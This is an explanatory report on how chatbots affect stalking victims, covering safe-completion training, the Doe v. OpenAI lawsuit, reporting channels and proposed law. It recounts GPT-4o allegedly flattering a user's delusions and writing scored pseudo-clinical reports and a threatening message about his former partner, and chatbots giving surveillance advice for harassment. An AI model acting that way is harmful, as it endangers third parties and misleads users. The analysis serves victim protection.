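Developers used to train models to refuse according to what the user seemed to want. OpenAI's researchers found this brittle, because a model could refuse a request that sounded malicious and then fully answer an innocent-sounding request for the same information. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that scores the answer instead:

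reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer to the woman's question about tracking that combines good protective advice with instructions for tracking someone might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A guide to checking her own car, phone and accounts might score 0.8 and 1, giving a reward of 0.8. These scores are invented, but they show why this training should favour the guide.

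On ambiguous requests, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave safe answers about 9 percentage points more often than o3, an older model trained to refuse. The two models differ in other ways, but safety on such requests also improved in a controlled experiment that changed only the safety training.

The safety score is based partly on OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing, whose test is whether an answer would make it easier to do harm. Advice to destroy a tracker could pass that test, because the person at risk is the one who follows it. This may help explain why GPT-5, which was trained with this method, still gave damaging advice on 13 of the 50 questions from r/Stalking. For questions about abuse, the safety score should also count the risk to a victim who acts on the answer.

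The guide has to be concrete to be useful, and a vague answer isn't necessarily safer. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Answers that stayed on the risky subject but kept to generalities were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for answers that did what was asked. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe 19% of the time. In the woman's case, the general answer would be an overview of how stalkers track people, and the safer one would give her steps for checking her own belongings.

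Models wrote and graded these requests, which cover many kinds of harm besides stalking. Models may also have given vague answers to the riskier requests, which would exaggerate the benefit of changing the task. The difference is still large enough to justify testing the approach on victims' questions. Uppaal and colleagues also found that rewording a request changed whether the answer was safe in about a quarter of cases, so a test should include several wordings of each question.

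A stalker can still learn something from a guide to detecting tracking. The assistant can limit this by declining to rank tracking methods by how hard they are to find or to discuss whether a particular method would escape the checks. Follow-up questions may also help the assistant judge the user's intent. A victim will probably ask what to do about something she has found, and the assistant should become more careful if the questions move from the user's own belongings to someone else's phone or car.

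Some people, including consultants at tech-abuse clinics, need to know how the attacks work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* argues that developers need trustworthy information about a user's real situation to avoid both refusing legitimate requests and answering harmful ones. A clinic could vouch for its staff, and a developer could then give them fuller answers. Victims should not have to pass such a check, because many have no police report or court order to show, and an abuser might see the application.

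### Referral to support services

An assistant can also refer a victim to people who know the local services and can plan with her over weeks. The chatbots' answers from September 2025 rarely included specific referrals. Social workers who reviewed the answers for Tabassum and colleagues noted that the resources offered were often educational pages, not hotlines, shelters or legal services.

Refuge has had the opposite problem. Pickering told McGlynn and colleagues that chatbots had begun to direct more people to services such as Refuge without working out which organisation each person needed. Reports to its helpline rose considerably, and many came from people for whom Refuge was not the right service. Staff have to sort these contacts before they can help anyone, which leaves less time for callers in danger. Both accounts can be true, because so many people use chatbots that even occasional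 referrals could overwhelm a charity.

An assistant could make a better referral by first asking which country the person is in, whether they are in danger now, who is stalking them and what kind of help they want. It could then name one suitable service and explain what it does. Someone stalked by a stranger may need a stalking organisation rather than a domestic abuse helpline. Developers should ask each service which cases it accepts and how many more it can handle before sending people there. McGlynn and colleagues note that services would need more money to take on this work, and the companies that send them callers could reasonably contribute.

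An assistant that refers a victim to a helpline should still give her the first safe steps, because the line may be busy or closed when she finds the tracker. It should also tell her to make contact from a device the abuser can't monitor. Developers need to be careful about referring victims to specialist chatbots. A review cited by Chang and colleagues found that 16 of 36 domestic violence chatbots had no privacy policy, so a victim couldn't find out who might read what she typed.

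## A victim's report to the developer: Doe v. OpenAI

A victim who knows which chatbot her stalker uses can write to the company that runs it. On 13 November 2025, a woman known in court papers as Jane Doe asked OpenAI to ban a former boyfriend who was using ChatGPT to harass her. OpenAI answered the next day and, by her account, never contacted her again. She sued the company in San Francisco five months later.

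Most of what is publicly known about the case comes from Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which Doe's lawyers wrote to persuade a court. Doe did not have the man's chat logs when she sued, so her account of what ChatGPT told him rests on documents and emails he sent her, his descriptions of the conversations and changes in his behaviour. She had better evidence of what OpenAI told him, because he had copied her in on that correspondence. All of these claims remain allegations until a court rules on the facts.

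### Psychological reports on a former girlfriend

According to the complaint, the man came to believe after months of heavy ChatGPT use that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. GPT-4o allegedly called it a breakthrough and told him that powerful forces were watching him. In July 2025, Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

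In the same email he wrote that ChatGPT used to disagree with him about his metabolism, but began to agree after thousands of hours of his input. If that is accurate, repetition changed the chatbot's answers, which fits what is known about sycophancy in long conversations.

After Doe ended the relationship, her former partner had GPT-4o assess her. It allegedly produced dozens of reports in clinical language, based only on his side of the story. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. Some mentioned a nonexistent citation style supposedly related to that of the American Psychological Association. He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

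He could have made the same accusations without a chatbot, but a colleague who would delete an angry email from somebody's former boyfriend might read a long document with scoring tables because it looks like a third party wrote it. Doe also told OpenAI that he could never have produced so much material by himself.

### A ban that lasted a day

On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated the man's account for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban and would consider no further appeals. The next day it apologised, told him it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored his access.

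Doe's lawyers write that a human member of the safety team made the second decision. OpenAI gave no reason in the emails the lawyers quote and has not publicly explained the reversal.

The complaint presents the reinstatement as an obvious mistake, partly because the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". However, the evidence for those titles is a screenshot that the man sent Doe around 25 September, almost four weeks after the reinstatement, so the reviewer may not have been able to see them.

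The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. Law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that the title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses (*Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, The Volokh Conspiracy). The complaint supports this guess, since it lists files the man made with ChatGPT, including one on that theory and another about 400 million such suffocations a night.

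The same theory might explain the original flag. A program that scans for plans to kill large numbers of people could flag pages about mass suffocation even if they had nothing to do with weapons. This is speculation, but if it is right, the reviewer may have correctly decided that the man wasn't building a weapon and never considered whether he was a danger to one particular woman. Doe's lawyers argue that his later arrest over bomb threats proved that the ban was justified. The arrest is much stronger evidence of what he had become by January than of what was in his account in August.

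His emails after the reinstatement are harder for OpenAI to explain. He wrote to its safety team to demand compensation and the return of his paid subscription, and linked to a ChatGPT report that named Doe, calling the report scientific research. On 31 August the team answered with instructions for logging in. He replied that this was a matter of life or death and that he was producing 215 scientific papers too fast to read them. OpenAI could have learned all of this without searching his conversations. However, an employee handling login problems may not have opened the link, and the complaint contains no evidence that anyone did.

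### The notice and the threats

On 13 November the man sent OpenAI another email about his medical discoveries and blind-copied Doe. She forwarded it to the same two company addresses with a formal notice of abuse. She gave his name and email address, called him her stalker, described the reports and the people who had received them, and asked for a permanent ban. She also offered to supply documents.

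OpenAI replied from its general support address, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling" and saying it was reviewing the information. The writer signed with only a first name and gave no direct contact details. Doe heard nothing more. OpenAI may still have looked into her report, but it says it suspended the account the following April.

OpenAI had grounds to act without deciding whether the man was ill or violent. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's usage policies banned harassment, defamation, unauthorised profiling of individuals and "social scoring". The reports appear to fall under all four.

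Two days after Doe's notice, he left her a voicemail accusing her of harming young people. The complaint does not suggest that he knew she had reported him. On 31 December he threatened her with prison or injury to her legs, and in January he texted her to ask who was going to kill her. He also allegedly had ChatGPT encode a message saying that Doe had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive, then sent it to her and her family. Her lawyers call this a death threat. The message could have come from a worried friend, but Doe had told OpenAI in November that this user was her stalker.

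Police arrested him in January 2026. He faced four felony counts covering bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and a separate warrant for misdemeanour electronic harassment and stalking, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The state took too long to move him there from jail, so on 8 April a judge ordered his release and dismissed the felony charges.

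### What Doe asked for and what the judge granted

Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI's lawyers the day the court ordered his release. She filed suit on 9 April and applied for an emergency order. Judge Harold Kahn heard the application on 13 April and granted part of it, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports.

| Doe wanted OpenAI to | Result on 13 April |
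|---|---|
| Block the man from ChatGPT and its other products | His accounts stay suspended until 6 May |
| Make sure he had no new accounts | No order reported, but OpenAI had offered to take some steps |
| Tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT | No order reported |
| Warn the police and other potential victims of any threat it had reason to suspect | No order reported |
| Preserve and hand over his complete chat logs | Copies go to her lawyers by 17 April |

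The two sides disagree about when OpenAI suspended him. OpenAI says it did so on 8 April, when it was, in Bloomberg Government's words, "first informed of the situation". Doe's lawyers write that OpenAI offered to suspend him on 9 April, after learning of the application. OpenAI had answered Doe's notice five months earlier, so "first informed" makes sense only if it refers to his release.

According to Futurism, one of Doe's lawyers told the San Francisco Standard that the man threatened Doe again after he got out. The lawyer added that OpenAI could provide information about his location and plans if it were willing to cooperate.

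Kahn was due to decide on 6 May whether to extend the suspension. There seem to be no news reports of that hearing, so it is unclear whether the ban continued, what the logs contained or where the case stands now. California has coordinated several lawsuits over GPT-4o in the same San Francisco court, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, but it is unclear whether Doe's is one of them.

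### OpenAI's response and the legal claims

OpenAI has said little about the facts. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts. The spokesperson added that OpenAI, with help from mental health clinicians, had kept improving how ChatGPT recognises distress, calms conversations and directs people to real-world support. These comments concern users in distress and do not address how OpenAI handles reports from people whom its users harass.

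The complaint makes six claims, two of which concern warnings:

- Negligent entrustment: OpenAI gave a product to someone it should have known would misuse it, much as a car owner might lend the keys to a drunk driver.
- Negligence: OpenAI was careless in designing GPT-4o, in restoring the account and in handling Doe's notice.
- Defective design: GPT-4o was unreasonably dangerous. California has two tests for this, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. One asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the other whether the risks of the design outweigh its benefits, given what a safer design would cost.
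- Failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence: OpenAI did not tell the public that ChatGPT could reinforce delusions about real people.
- Unfair competition: among other things, ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence.

Courts have not yet decided whether such claims can succeed against AI companies. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a suit against Character Technologies in which a federal judge let design and warning claims go ahead but left open whether a chatbot is a "product". The parties settled before the court resolved that question.

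Doe will also have to show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in what happened to her. An outside lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* said she may struggle to prove the alleged harms. The man might have been delusional anyway, and he could have left a voicemail without a chatbot. Her claim about the November notice looks easier to prove than her claims about the design of GPT-4o. She would need to show what OpenAI knew, what it did next and which later harm a ban would have prevented, but not how a chatbot changes someone's mind. However, this claim covers only harm after the notice, and he had already sent out many of the reports by then.

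### Whether a company must warn the person in danger

California has dealt with a similar question about therapists. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a woman who had rejected him. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, which can include warning them.

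California's legislature later narrowed the rule. A therapist can now be liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

Unlike an AI company, a therapist meets patients, has training in judging risk and sees a limited number of people. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and nobody at the company will ever assess most of them. But it has a written record of each conversation, which most therapists don't.

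In Doe's application for the emergency order, Edelson PC cites California decisions holding that people must not expose others to an unreasonable risk from the foreseeable conduct of a third person, rather than relying on Tarasoff. On this view, OpenAI did more than fail to rescue her, because its product wrote the reports and its staff restored his account. A court that accepted this argument would not need to compare ChatGPT to a therapist, but if it saw OpenAI as a bystander, it would probably require a special relationship before imposing a duty.

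In another case, a woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

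The argument that OpenAI could not have known is weaker in Doe's case because she told the company what was happening. But the notice her lawyers quote describes harassment and increasingly unpredictable behaviour, with no threat of violence. On that evidence, even a therapist might not have had a duty to warn in November. Doe also knew that the man was targeting her, so a warning would have mattered more to anyone else who was named in his chats without knowing it.

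In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it promised the Canadian government that it would strengthen its referral procedure and set up direct contacts with police. Doe's lawyers argue that these statements already commit OpenAI to notifying police or potential victims, but the passages they quote mention only the police.

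The imminent-threat requirement suits cases like that of the Florida man OpenAI reported to the FBI for planning a kidnapping and murder. But stalking often has no planned date, and harassment can ruin someone's life for a year without an attack ever looking imminent. OpenAI could ban a man like Doe's former boyfriend under its usage policies long before it had reason to call the police.

Another case may bring the question back to court. Hindustan Times' *She didn't act alone* (2026) reports that a North Carolina man who survived an alleged poisoning sued OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan his murder. OpenAI has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*.

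### Free speech, privacy and false alarms

Volokh objects to the emergency order because it restricts the speech of a man who wasn't a party to the case. OpenAI may cut off a user whenever its own rules allow. The First Amendment doesn't prevent this because it limits the government, including courts, and not private companies. Volokh asks whether a judge could likewise order Google to close someone's Gmail account because that person may have used it for a crime.

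OpenAI made a similar point at the hearing, according to Volokh's research assistant, who listened to it. Its lawyers relied on Packingham v. North Carolina, a 2017 US Supreme Court decision that struck down a state law keeping registered sex offenders off social media. They argued that a ban on using ChatGPT for any purpose would be far too broad, since the man might also use it to look things up. As far as Volokh knows, the judge did not discuss the man's rights.

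The comparison with Packingham is limited because that law shut a whole class of people out of most major social networks, whereas Kahn's order applied to one man and one company's accounts for about three weeks. The Volokh Conspiracy allows that such an emergency order might be justified, especially if a court has already found that the person committed a crime and is seriously unwell. The objection about procedure is harder to answer, because nobody spoke for the man at the hearing and a court had recently found him unfit to stand trial. The judge could have appointed a lawyer for him before any longer ban. Doe could also seek a restraining order forbidding the man to harass her by any means, and he would get a chance to respond in that proceeding. The restraining order would also cover harassment using other chatbots, but it would protect her only if he obeyed it.

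Doe's request for the complete chat logs raises a privacy problem. The logs may contain threats she needs to know about, but also the man's medical history and secrets about other people. An abuser could also bring a suit like hers, claim that his former partner was using a chatbot to harass him, and ask for her conversations, which might include her new address and her plans for the children. Sending the logs to lawyers first, as Kahn did, reduces this danger. A judge could reduce it further by having a neutral person pick out the passages that concern the plaintiff's safety.

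Wider monitoring would affect people who have hurt nobody. Someone who confides a violent thought to a chatbot may want help not acting on it, and may keep quiet if a stranger could read it and call the police. Justice William Clark made much the same objection in his Tarasoff dissent, arguing that a duty to warn would deter dangerous people from getting treatment.

Monitoring also produces false alarms, and the August flag may have been one. A report from a victim can help sort these from the real cases. Suppose that an automated flag is right one time in 12, so the odds that a flagged user is dangerous are 1 to 11. Suppose also that detailed reports from named victims arrive 20 times as often about dangerous flagged users as about the others. A flagged user who is also the subject of such a report then has odds of:

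(1 ÷ 11) × 20 = 20 ÷ 11

That is a probability of about 65%. The numbers are invented, but a flag and a report together can justify a careful human review even when neither is conclusive alone. The calculation also assumes that few reports are malicious. An abuser could report his victim in the same words Doe used, so the reviewer has to check the report against the account. In Doe's case that would have been easy, because she described a scored assessment of herself that the user had generated with ChatGPT.

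### Where the process could have gone otherwise

If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI had several chances to act before Doe sued.

| Date | What OpenAI could have done | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Check for danger to particular people before restoring the account | ChatGPT might have stopped writing reports about Doe |
| 31 August 2025 | Pass his emails from login support to a safety reviewer | The reviewer would have seen a report that named her |
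| 14 November 2025 | Read her notice together with the August file, then ban or restrict him | He would have lost the account before the threats of violence began |
| 31 December 2025 | Have ChatGPT refuse to write about her, because of the notice | It would not have encoded the message to her family |
| January 2026 | Preserve the logs and respond quickly to any request from investigators | Prosecutors might have had more evidence of stalking |

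The last row is the least certain. Doe's lawyers believe that OpenAI gave prosecutors no help, but they don't allege that prosecutors asked for any. They also argue that the logs could have kept the man confined, which seems doubtful because he was released over a delay in moving him, not for lack of evidence.

November was probably OpenAI's best opportunity to intervene. By then it had his name, a named victim, an earlier flag and emails that suggested he was unwell, and it had already banned him. Another ban might not have stopped the voicemails, and he could have moved to another chatbot, though he would have had to start again without the months of conversations in which ChatGPT had agreed with him. A sudden ban might also have made him angrier, as tech-abuse clinics warn. Doe had offered to talk immediately, so OpenAI could have asked her whether she was safe and told her when the ban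 would take effect.

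## How people who are not users can report or be warned

Jane Doe reported her stalker to OpenAI by email but couldn't link to his private chats. Older protections exist for people who don't use a product. Phones warn people about unwanted Bluetooth trackers, US law makes websites take down intimate images shared without consent, and European regulators give expert organisations a faster way to complain to online platforms. Some features of these protections would also work for chatbots.

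### The developers' forms

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all accept some reports from people who are not users. OpenAI sets out its terms in *Report Content*, Anthropic in *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, and xAI in *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026). Google has one form for fake images of real people made with its AI tools and another for intimate images on any of its services. Grok's general rules are in the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), where xAI now uses the name SpaceXSI.

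| Form or route | Who can report | What they have to supply | What they hear back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general | Outsiders too; no sign-in for shared chats | Links where available, an explanation, a statement of good faith | A receipt |
| Anthropic, general | Users and the public | Content that someone shared publicly or that the reporter got from Claude | No reply promised |
| Google, fake images | Signed-in adults who pass a selfie check | One image or video made with Google's AI | A receipt, then no updates |
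| Google, intimate images | The person shown or someone acting for them | A name and links | The result, by email |
| xAI, intimate images | Anyone | The content and a short explanation | The outcome |
| xAI, other abuse | Users in Grok, or anyone by email | Not specified | No reply promised |

Most of these routes require the reporter to be able to see what they are reporting. OpenAI also has reporting buttons inside ChatGPT, but they only cover conversations, shared links and custom chatbots that the reporter can open. Google requires people to sign in to report a problem with Gemini, according to its page *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. A woman whose former partner is asking Gemini about her has no conversation to flag and no image to upload. Grok's rules ban stalking and doxing, but the only form xAI offers to people without an account is for intimate images.

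OpenAI's form comes closest to what she needs, because she can describe the problem without providing a link. However, OpenAI asks anyone reporting illegal content to name the law that was broken, if possible, and warns that it may be unable to act without enough information.

Replies may also be rare. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes posing as a 13-year-old Irish girl in September 2025 and reporting 20 harmful ChatGPT answers through this form. After two weeks it had received one reply, which didn't identify the report it was answering. This was one test from one account, and a company might treat 20 similar reports as duplicates. The reports also concerned self-harm and eating disorders, so the test can't establish how OpenAI treats reports of stalking.

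OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company finds and handles dangerous users through automated flags, human review, bans, appeals and referrals to the police, but it describes no way for an outsider to start a review. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. That report would be a good place to state how many cases began with a complaint from someone who wasn't a user.

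### Alerts for Bluetooth trackers

A Bluetooth tracker is a small tag for keys or luggage. Other people's phones pick up its signal and pass its position to the owner. Turk and colleagues list Apple's AirTag among the technologies abusers often misuse, and argue that a checklist like HARMS would have helped its designers.

When a tracking tag is away from its owner, its signal marks it as separated. If the victim's own phone keeps detecting the same separated tag in different places, it alerts them. The victim can then read instructions for dealing with the tag and make it play a sound. Apple and Google introduced alerts based on a shared standard in May 2024, so an iPhone can warn its user about a compatible tag made for Android, and vice versa.

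A person can get an alert about a tracking tag without having an account with its maker, suspecting that someone is tracking her, or convincing an employee first. But the alert only comes after the tag has travelled with her for a while, possibly to her home. It can also be a false alarm, for instance when she has borrowed someone's tagged keys. Getting no alert doesn't prove that she is safe, because the system doesn't recognise every kind of tracker.

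After an alert, she must also work out what to do next, and she may find little official help. The Australian websites that Srirag and colleagues classified had almost no advice on checking devices, a category that includes scanning for trackers, and almost no information about reporting abuse to institutions. Many of the pages were written for readers at the end of secondary school or the start of university, which makes them difficult for a frightened person who has just received an alert.

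### Removing intimate images

The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, and platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply with its rules for removing nonconsensual intimate images. A platform that receives a valid request from the person shown has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. According to National Law Review, the request must include enough information for the platform to contact that person. If the platform doesn't act, the person can complain through a website run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces the removal rules. Platforms face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

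The FTC has since sent warning letters to 12 companies whose tools make fake nude images from ordinary photos. It wrote that the companies appear to have no removal process, and threatened legal action (FTC). This matters for AI developers because the law was written mainly for sites that host what users post. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) argues that the law's definition leaves the duties of companies that only build image generators unclear. The FTC treats such tools as covered, but that is the agency's position, not a court ruling.

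Harlan and colleagues also went through the reporting steps on seven platforms between February and May 2026, mostly before the deadline. All seven had at least one route for people without an account, though some steered them towards logging in. None gave a clear timetable for a decision or a way to ask questions afterwards. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, which found that more than half of the people who had reported intimate images got no response, and that 41% had reported content more than three times to get a response.

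The US Take It Down Act has at least improved the companies' rules. X's page *US Take It Down Act* now promises people without an account removal within 48 hours and notice of the outcome, and xAI promises the same for Grok. The law doesn't require the companies to publish figures that would show whether they keep these promises.

A victim who hasn't yet found her image online, or wants to stop it spreading, can use StopNCII, a voluntary registry. Her device turns the image into a short code called a hash and sends only the hash, so she doesn't have to show the picture to a stranger. Participating platforms compare it with the hashes of what their users upload, so she doesn't have to report every copy. But an abuser with an image generator can make a new picture, and its hash won't match.

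### Trusted flaggers

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), national regulators can recognise expert organisations as trusted flaggers, whose notices online platforms must prioritise. One French trusted flagger, Point de Contact, sent 29,640 notices in 2025, and platforms removed 28,800 pieces of content, or 97%, according to Better Internet for Kids. For child protection content, the rate was 99.88%. Such content is often illegal regardless of who posted it or what happened before, so a reviewer can judge it quickly. A polite message that frightens one woman is much harder to assess, so a stalking charity is unlikely to achieve a 97% removal rate.

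In an older experiment that is closer to stalking, Twitter let Women, Action & the Media (WAM!), an American advocacy group, report harassment on behalf of victims in 2014. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) found that WAM! received 811 reports and passed on 161. Twitter suspended 70 accounts, issued 18 warnings and deleted one account. WAM! used the same forms as everyone else, but its reports seemed to get faster attention. It also spared Twitter's staff a lot of sorting by screening the reports first. Someone has to pay for that work, and Refuge's helpline is already struggling with misdirected referrals from chatbots.

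Platforms don't always follow the rules on trusted flaggers. A review of Digital Services Act (DSA) audits by the consultancy KPMG lists these rules among those that drew the most negative opinions from auditors.

The legal position is less clear for chatbots. The duty to prioritise trusted flaggers applies to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. A private chat isn't public, but ChatGPT also has public parts, such as shared links and its catalogue of custom chatbots. Its search feature had an average of about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. OpenAI already includes trusted flaggers' notices in its figures, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. It could therefore accept reports about a user's conduct from the same organisations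 without waiting for a court to decide whether it must.

### What carries over to private chats

For private chats, a company can use the account-free form, the deadline and the promise to report the outcome, but it can't ask for a link because there is no public page. Instead, a victim can give the user's name, email address or phone number, if she knows them, and copies of what he sent her. The company can use these to look for his account.

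If a victim doesn't know which account her stalker uses, the company might search for text he sent her. For example, if he sent her a long report that he says a chatbot wrote, she could submit it, and the company could check whether its model had recently produced the same passage. This is similar to hash matching, but it would fail if he had rewritten the text or the company no longer had the conversation. It could also reveal who anonymous writers are, so the company should never tell the person who submits a text whose account it came from.

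Deleting a chat isn't much of a remedy either, since it doesn't take back a message he has already sent. She needs the company to stop its product from helping him, either by restricting what the model will do about her or by closing his account.

Phones can warn people about an unknown tracking tag, but a similar automatic alert when a chatbot user keeps asking about someone is the protection that transfers least well. Many of the people who talk at length about a partner are victims. A woman who asks how to leave her husband would be in serious danger if the company told him she had been discussing him. The company would also need contact details for everyone its users mention. Any warning should therefore follow a human review of a specific threat, and reach the person through the police or an advocate where possible.

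### What a victim-centred channel needs

*Reporting Revenge Porn* (2021) recognised that a victim may learn of abuse that took place on a platform she doesn't use. Designers of a channel for reporting chatbot users should treat this as the normal case.

- No account: she shouldn't have to accept the terms of the company whose product someone is using against her, or give it more personal data than the case requires.
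- A named case handler: she should deal with one person, who can use a work alias for safety, and have a case number and a way to reply. The handler should keep the case open after a ban in case the stalker returns with a new account. OpenAI has promised the Canadian government better detection of repeat violators, and a victim may notice a return first.
- Preserved evidence: the company should copy the relevant chats and account records as soon as a credible report arrives, before the user can delete them, and set a date for reviewing whether to keep them. She should be able to choose which of her own messages to hand over. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023) recommends this kind of choice for encrypted messaging services.
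- A reported outcome: she should learn whether the company found a violation and whether the user has lost access, since she may need to change her safety plan that day.
- A protected identity: the user should not learn from the company that she complained. When Google removes an intimate image, its email to the content owner leaves out the reporter, the request and the reported links.
- Police contact by choice: the handler should ask before involving the police, except where the law requires a report or someone is in immediate danger. She may have good reasons to wait, for instance if the stalker is a police officer.
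- A route through advocates: a recognised organisation should be able to file for her, receive the replies and take over the correspondence if she can't bear to continue.

The evidence requirement has the clearest existing path to court. The company can keep the chats without showing them to the victim, and the police can request them through legal process. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests. A case number would help an officer ask for the right records.

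A user who has written about only one person may guess that she reported him if his account closes the next day, even if the company withholds her name. OpenAI keeps reports confidential but tells the content owner about any action it takes. The handler should agree the timing of any action with the victim and give the user a reason based on his own chats. The handler should also tell her at the outset that a court might later order the company to disclose her report.

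Harlan and colleagues want platforms to use victims' organisations as trusted flaggers, partly because a platform's own staff have a conflict of interest. Harlan's co-author Crockett has consulted for StopNCII and another such organisation, so she isn't neutral, but the WAM! experiment supports the idea. Victims should still be able to report without an advocate, because those in small towns may not have one.

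### When the abuser files the report

*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes how people use false reports to intimidate or harm private individuals. An abuser could file one to have his victim's account closed or to have a stranger read her plans for leaving. The Take It Down Act has the same weakness. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the American helpline for intimate image abuse, warns that the law lacks safeguards against false complaints and is "highly susceptible to abuse".

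Harlan and colleagues favour removing an image before checking whether it is lawful, since the platform can restore it if it is. That argument doesn't apply to closing a chatbot account, because a victim who loses hers may lose her notes about the abuse and a way of getting advice when she needs both.

Companies already have some checks against false reports, but these are not well suited to abusers who report their targets. OpenAI asks reporters to attest that they are telling the truth, but a determined liar will attest falsely. Anthropic can stop processing reports from people who often send unfounded ones, after a warning, but an abuser with one target may need only one report. Google's selfie check confirms who is complaining, but a man who makes a false complaint about his wife under his own name will pass it.

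As with Doe's report, the best check is to compare the complaint with the account. The reviewer should look for attempts to contact, watch, impersonate or discredit the person who complained, since long discussions of that person are common in victims' accounts too. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 reports are genuine and 100 come from abusers:

| The reviewer looks for | Matches in genuine reports | Matches in false reports |
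|---|---|---|
| Any long discussion of the reporter | 90%, or 810 | 80%, or 80 |
| Attempts to contact, watch or harm the reporter | 70%, or 630 | 5%, or 5 |

The percentages are invented. In this example, the stricter test protects 75 more victims from a wrongful ban but fails to confirm another 180 genuine reports. When a report is plausible but unconfirmed, a company can reduce the harm from missing genuine reports by leaving the account open and only stopping the model from helping the user find or write to the reporter. A falsely accused victim would lose little, as long as she could still get safety advice and help applying for a protection order. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) mentions a similarly mild step on the encrypted messenger Signal, where several reports against an account trigger a check that the user is human.

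A court order against the user is useful evidence, but a reviewer shouldn't require one or treat it as final, since an abuser may have obtained it by lying. An advocate who has known the victim for months can often explain a history that court documents and chat logs leave unclear.

Abusers can also file false reports to get information. An abuser who reports his wife may only want to know whether she uses ChatGPT, and he would find out if the company replied that it had "restricted her account". But real victims need to hear the outcome of their reports. The company could give a full answer only to people who have shown that material from the account reached them, or to a recognised advocate, and send everyone else a reply that doesn't reveal whether the account exists. Some real victims would then get less information than they deserve, including those whose stalker has only been searching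 for them.

Some decisions will still be wrong, so the accused user needs a way to appeal. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3%. The low rate might mean that most bans were right or that reviewers rarely change their minds. If a ban began with an outside report, a second reviewer should consider whether the person who complained could be the abuser, without revealing the report to the user.

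## Developers' rules and proposed law: the UK report of March 2026

When a victim reports a stalker to a chatbot company, the company will usually check whether the stalker broke its written rules. *Invisible No More*, by McGlynn and colleagues, examines those rules and the law of England and Wales, and proposes making it a crime to release a dangerous chatbot. The UK government has since chosen to extend existing online safety law instead.

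### How the researchers worked

The project ran for five months from November 2025. The researchers searched seven academic databases and the wider web for work on chatbots and violence against women. They judged 12 of 2,345 studies relevant and added four reports from bodies such as UNESCO. Only five of the 12 studies were peer-reviewed, and six were about one companion chatbot, Replika. In the study closest to stalking, Matteo Collu and colleagues asked chatbots for help with harassing a particular person and also got advice on surveillance.

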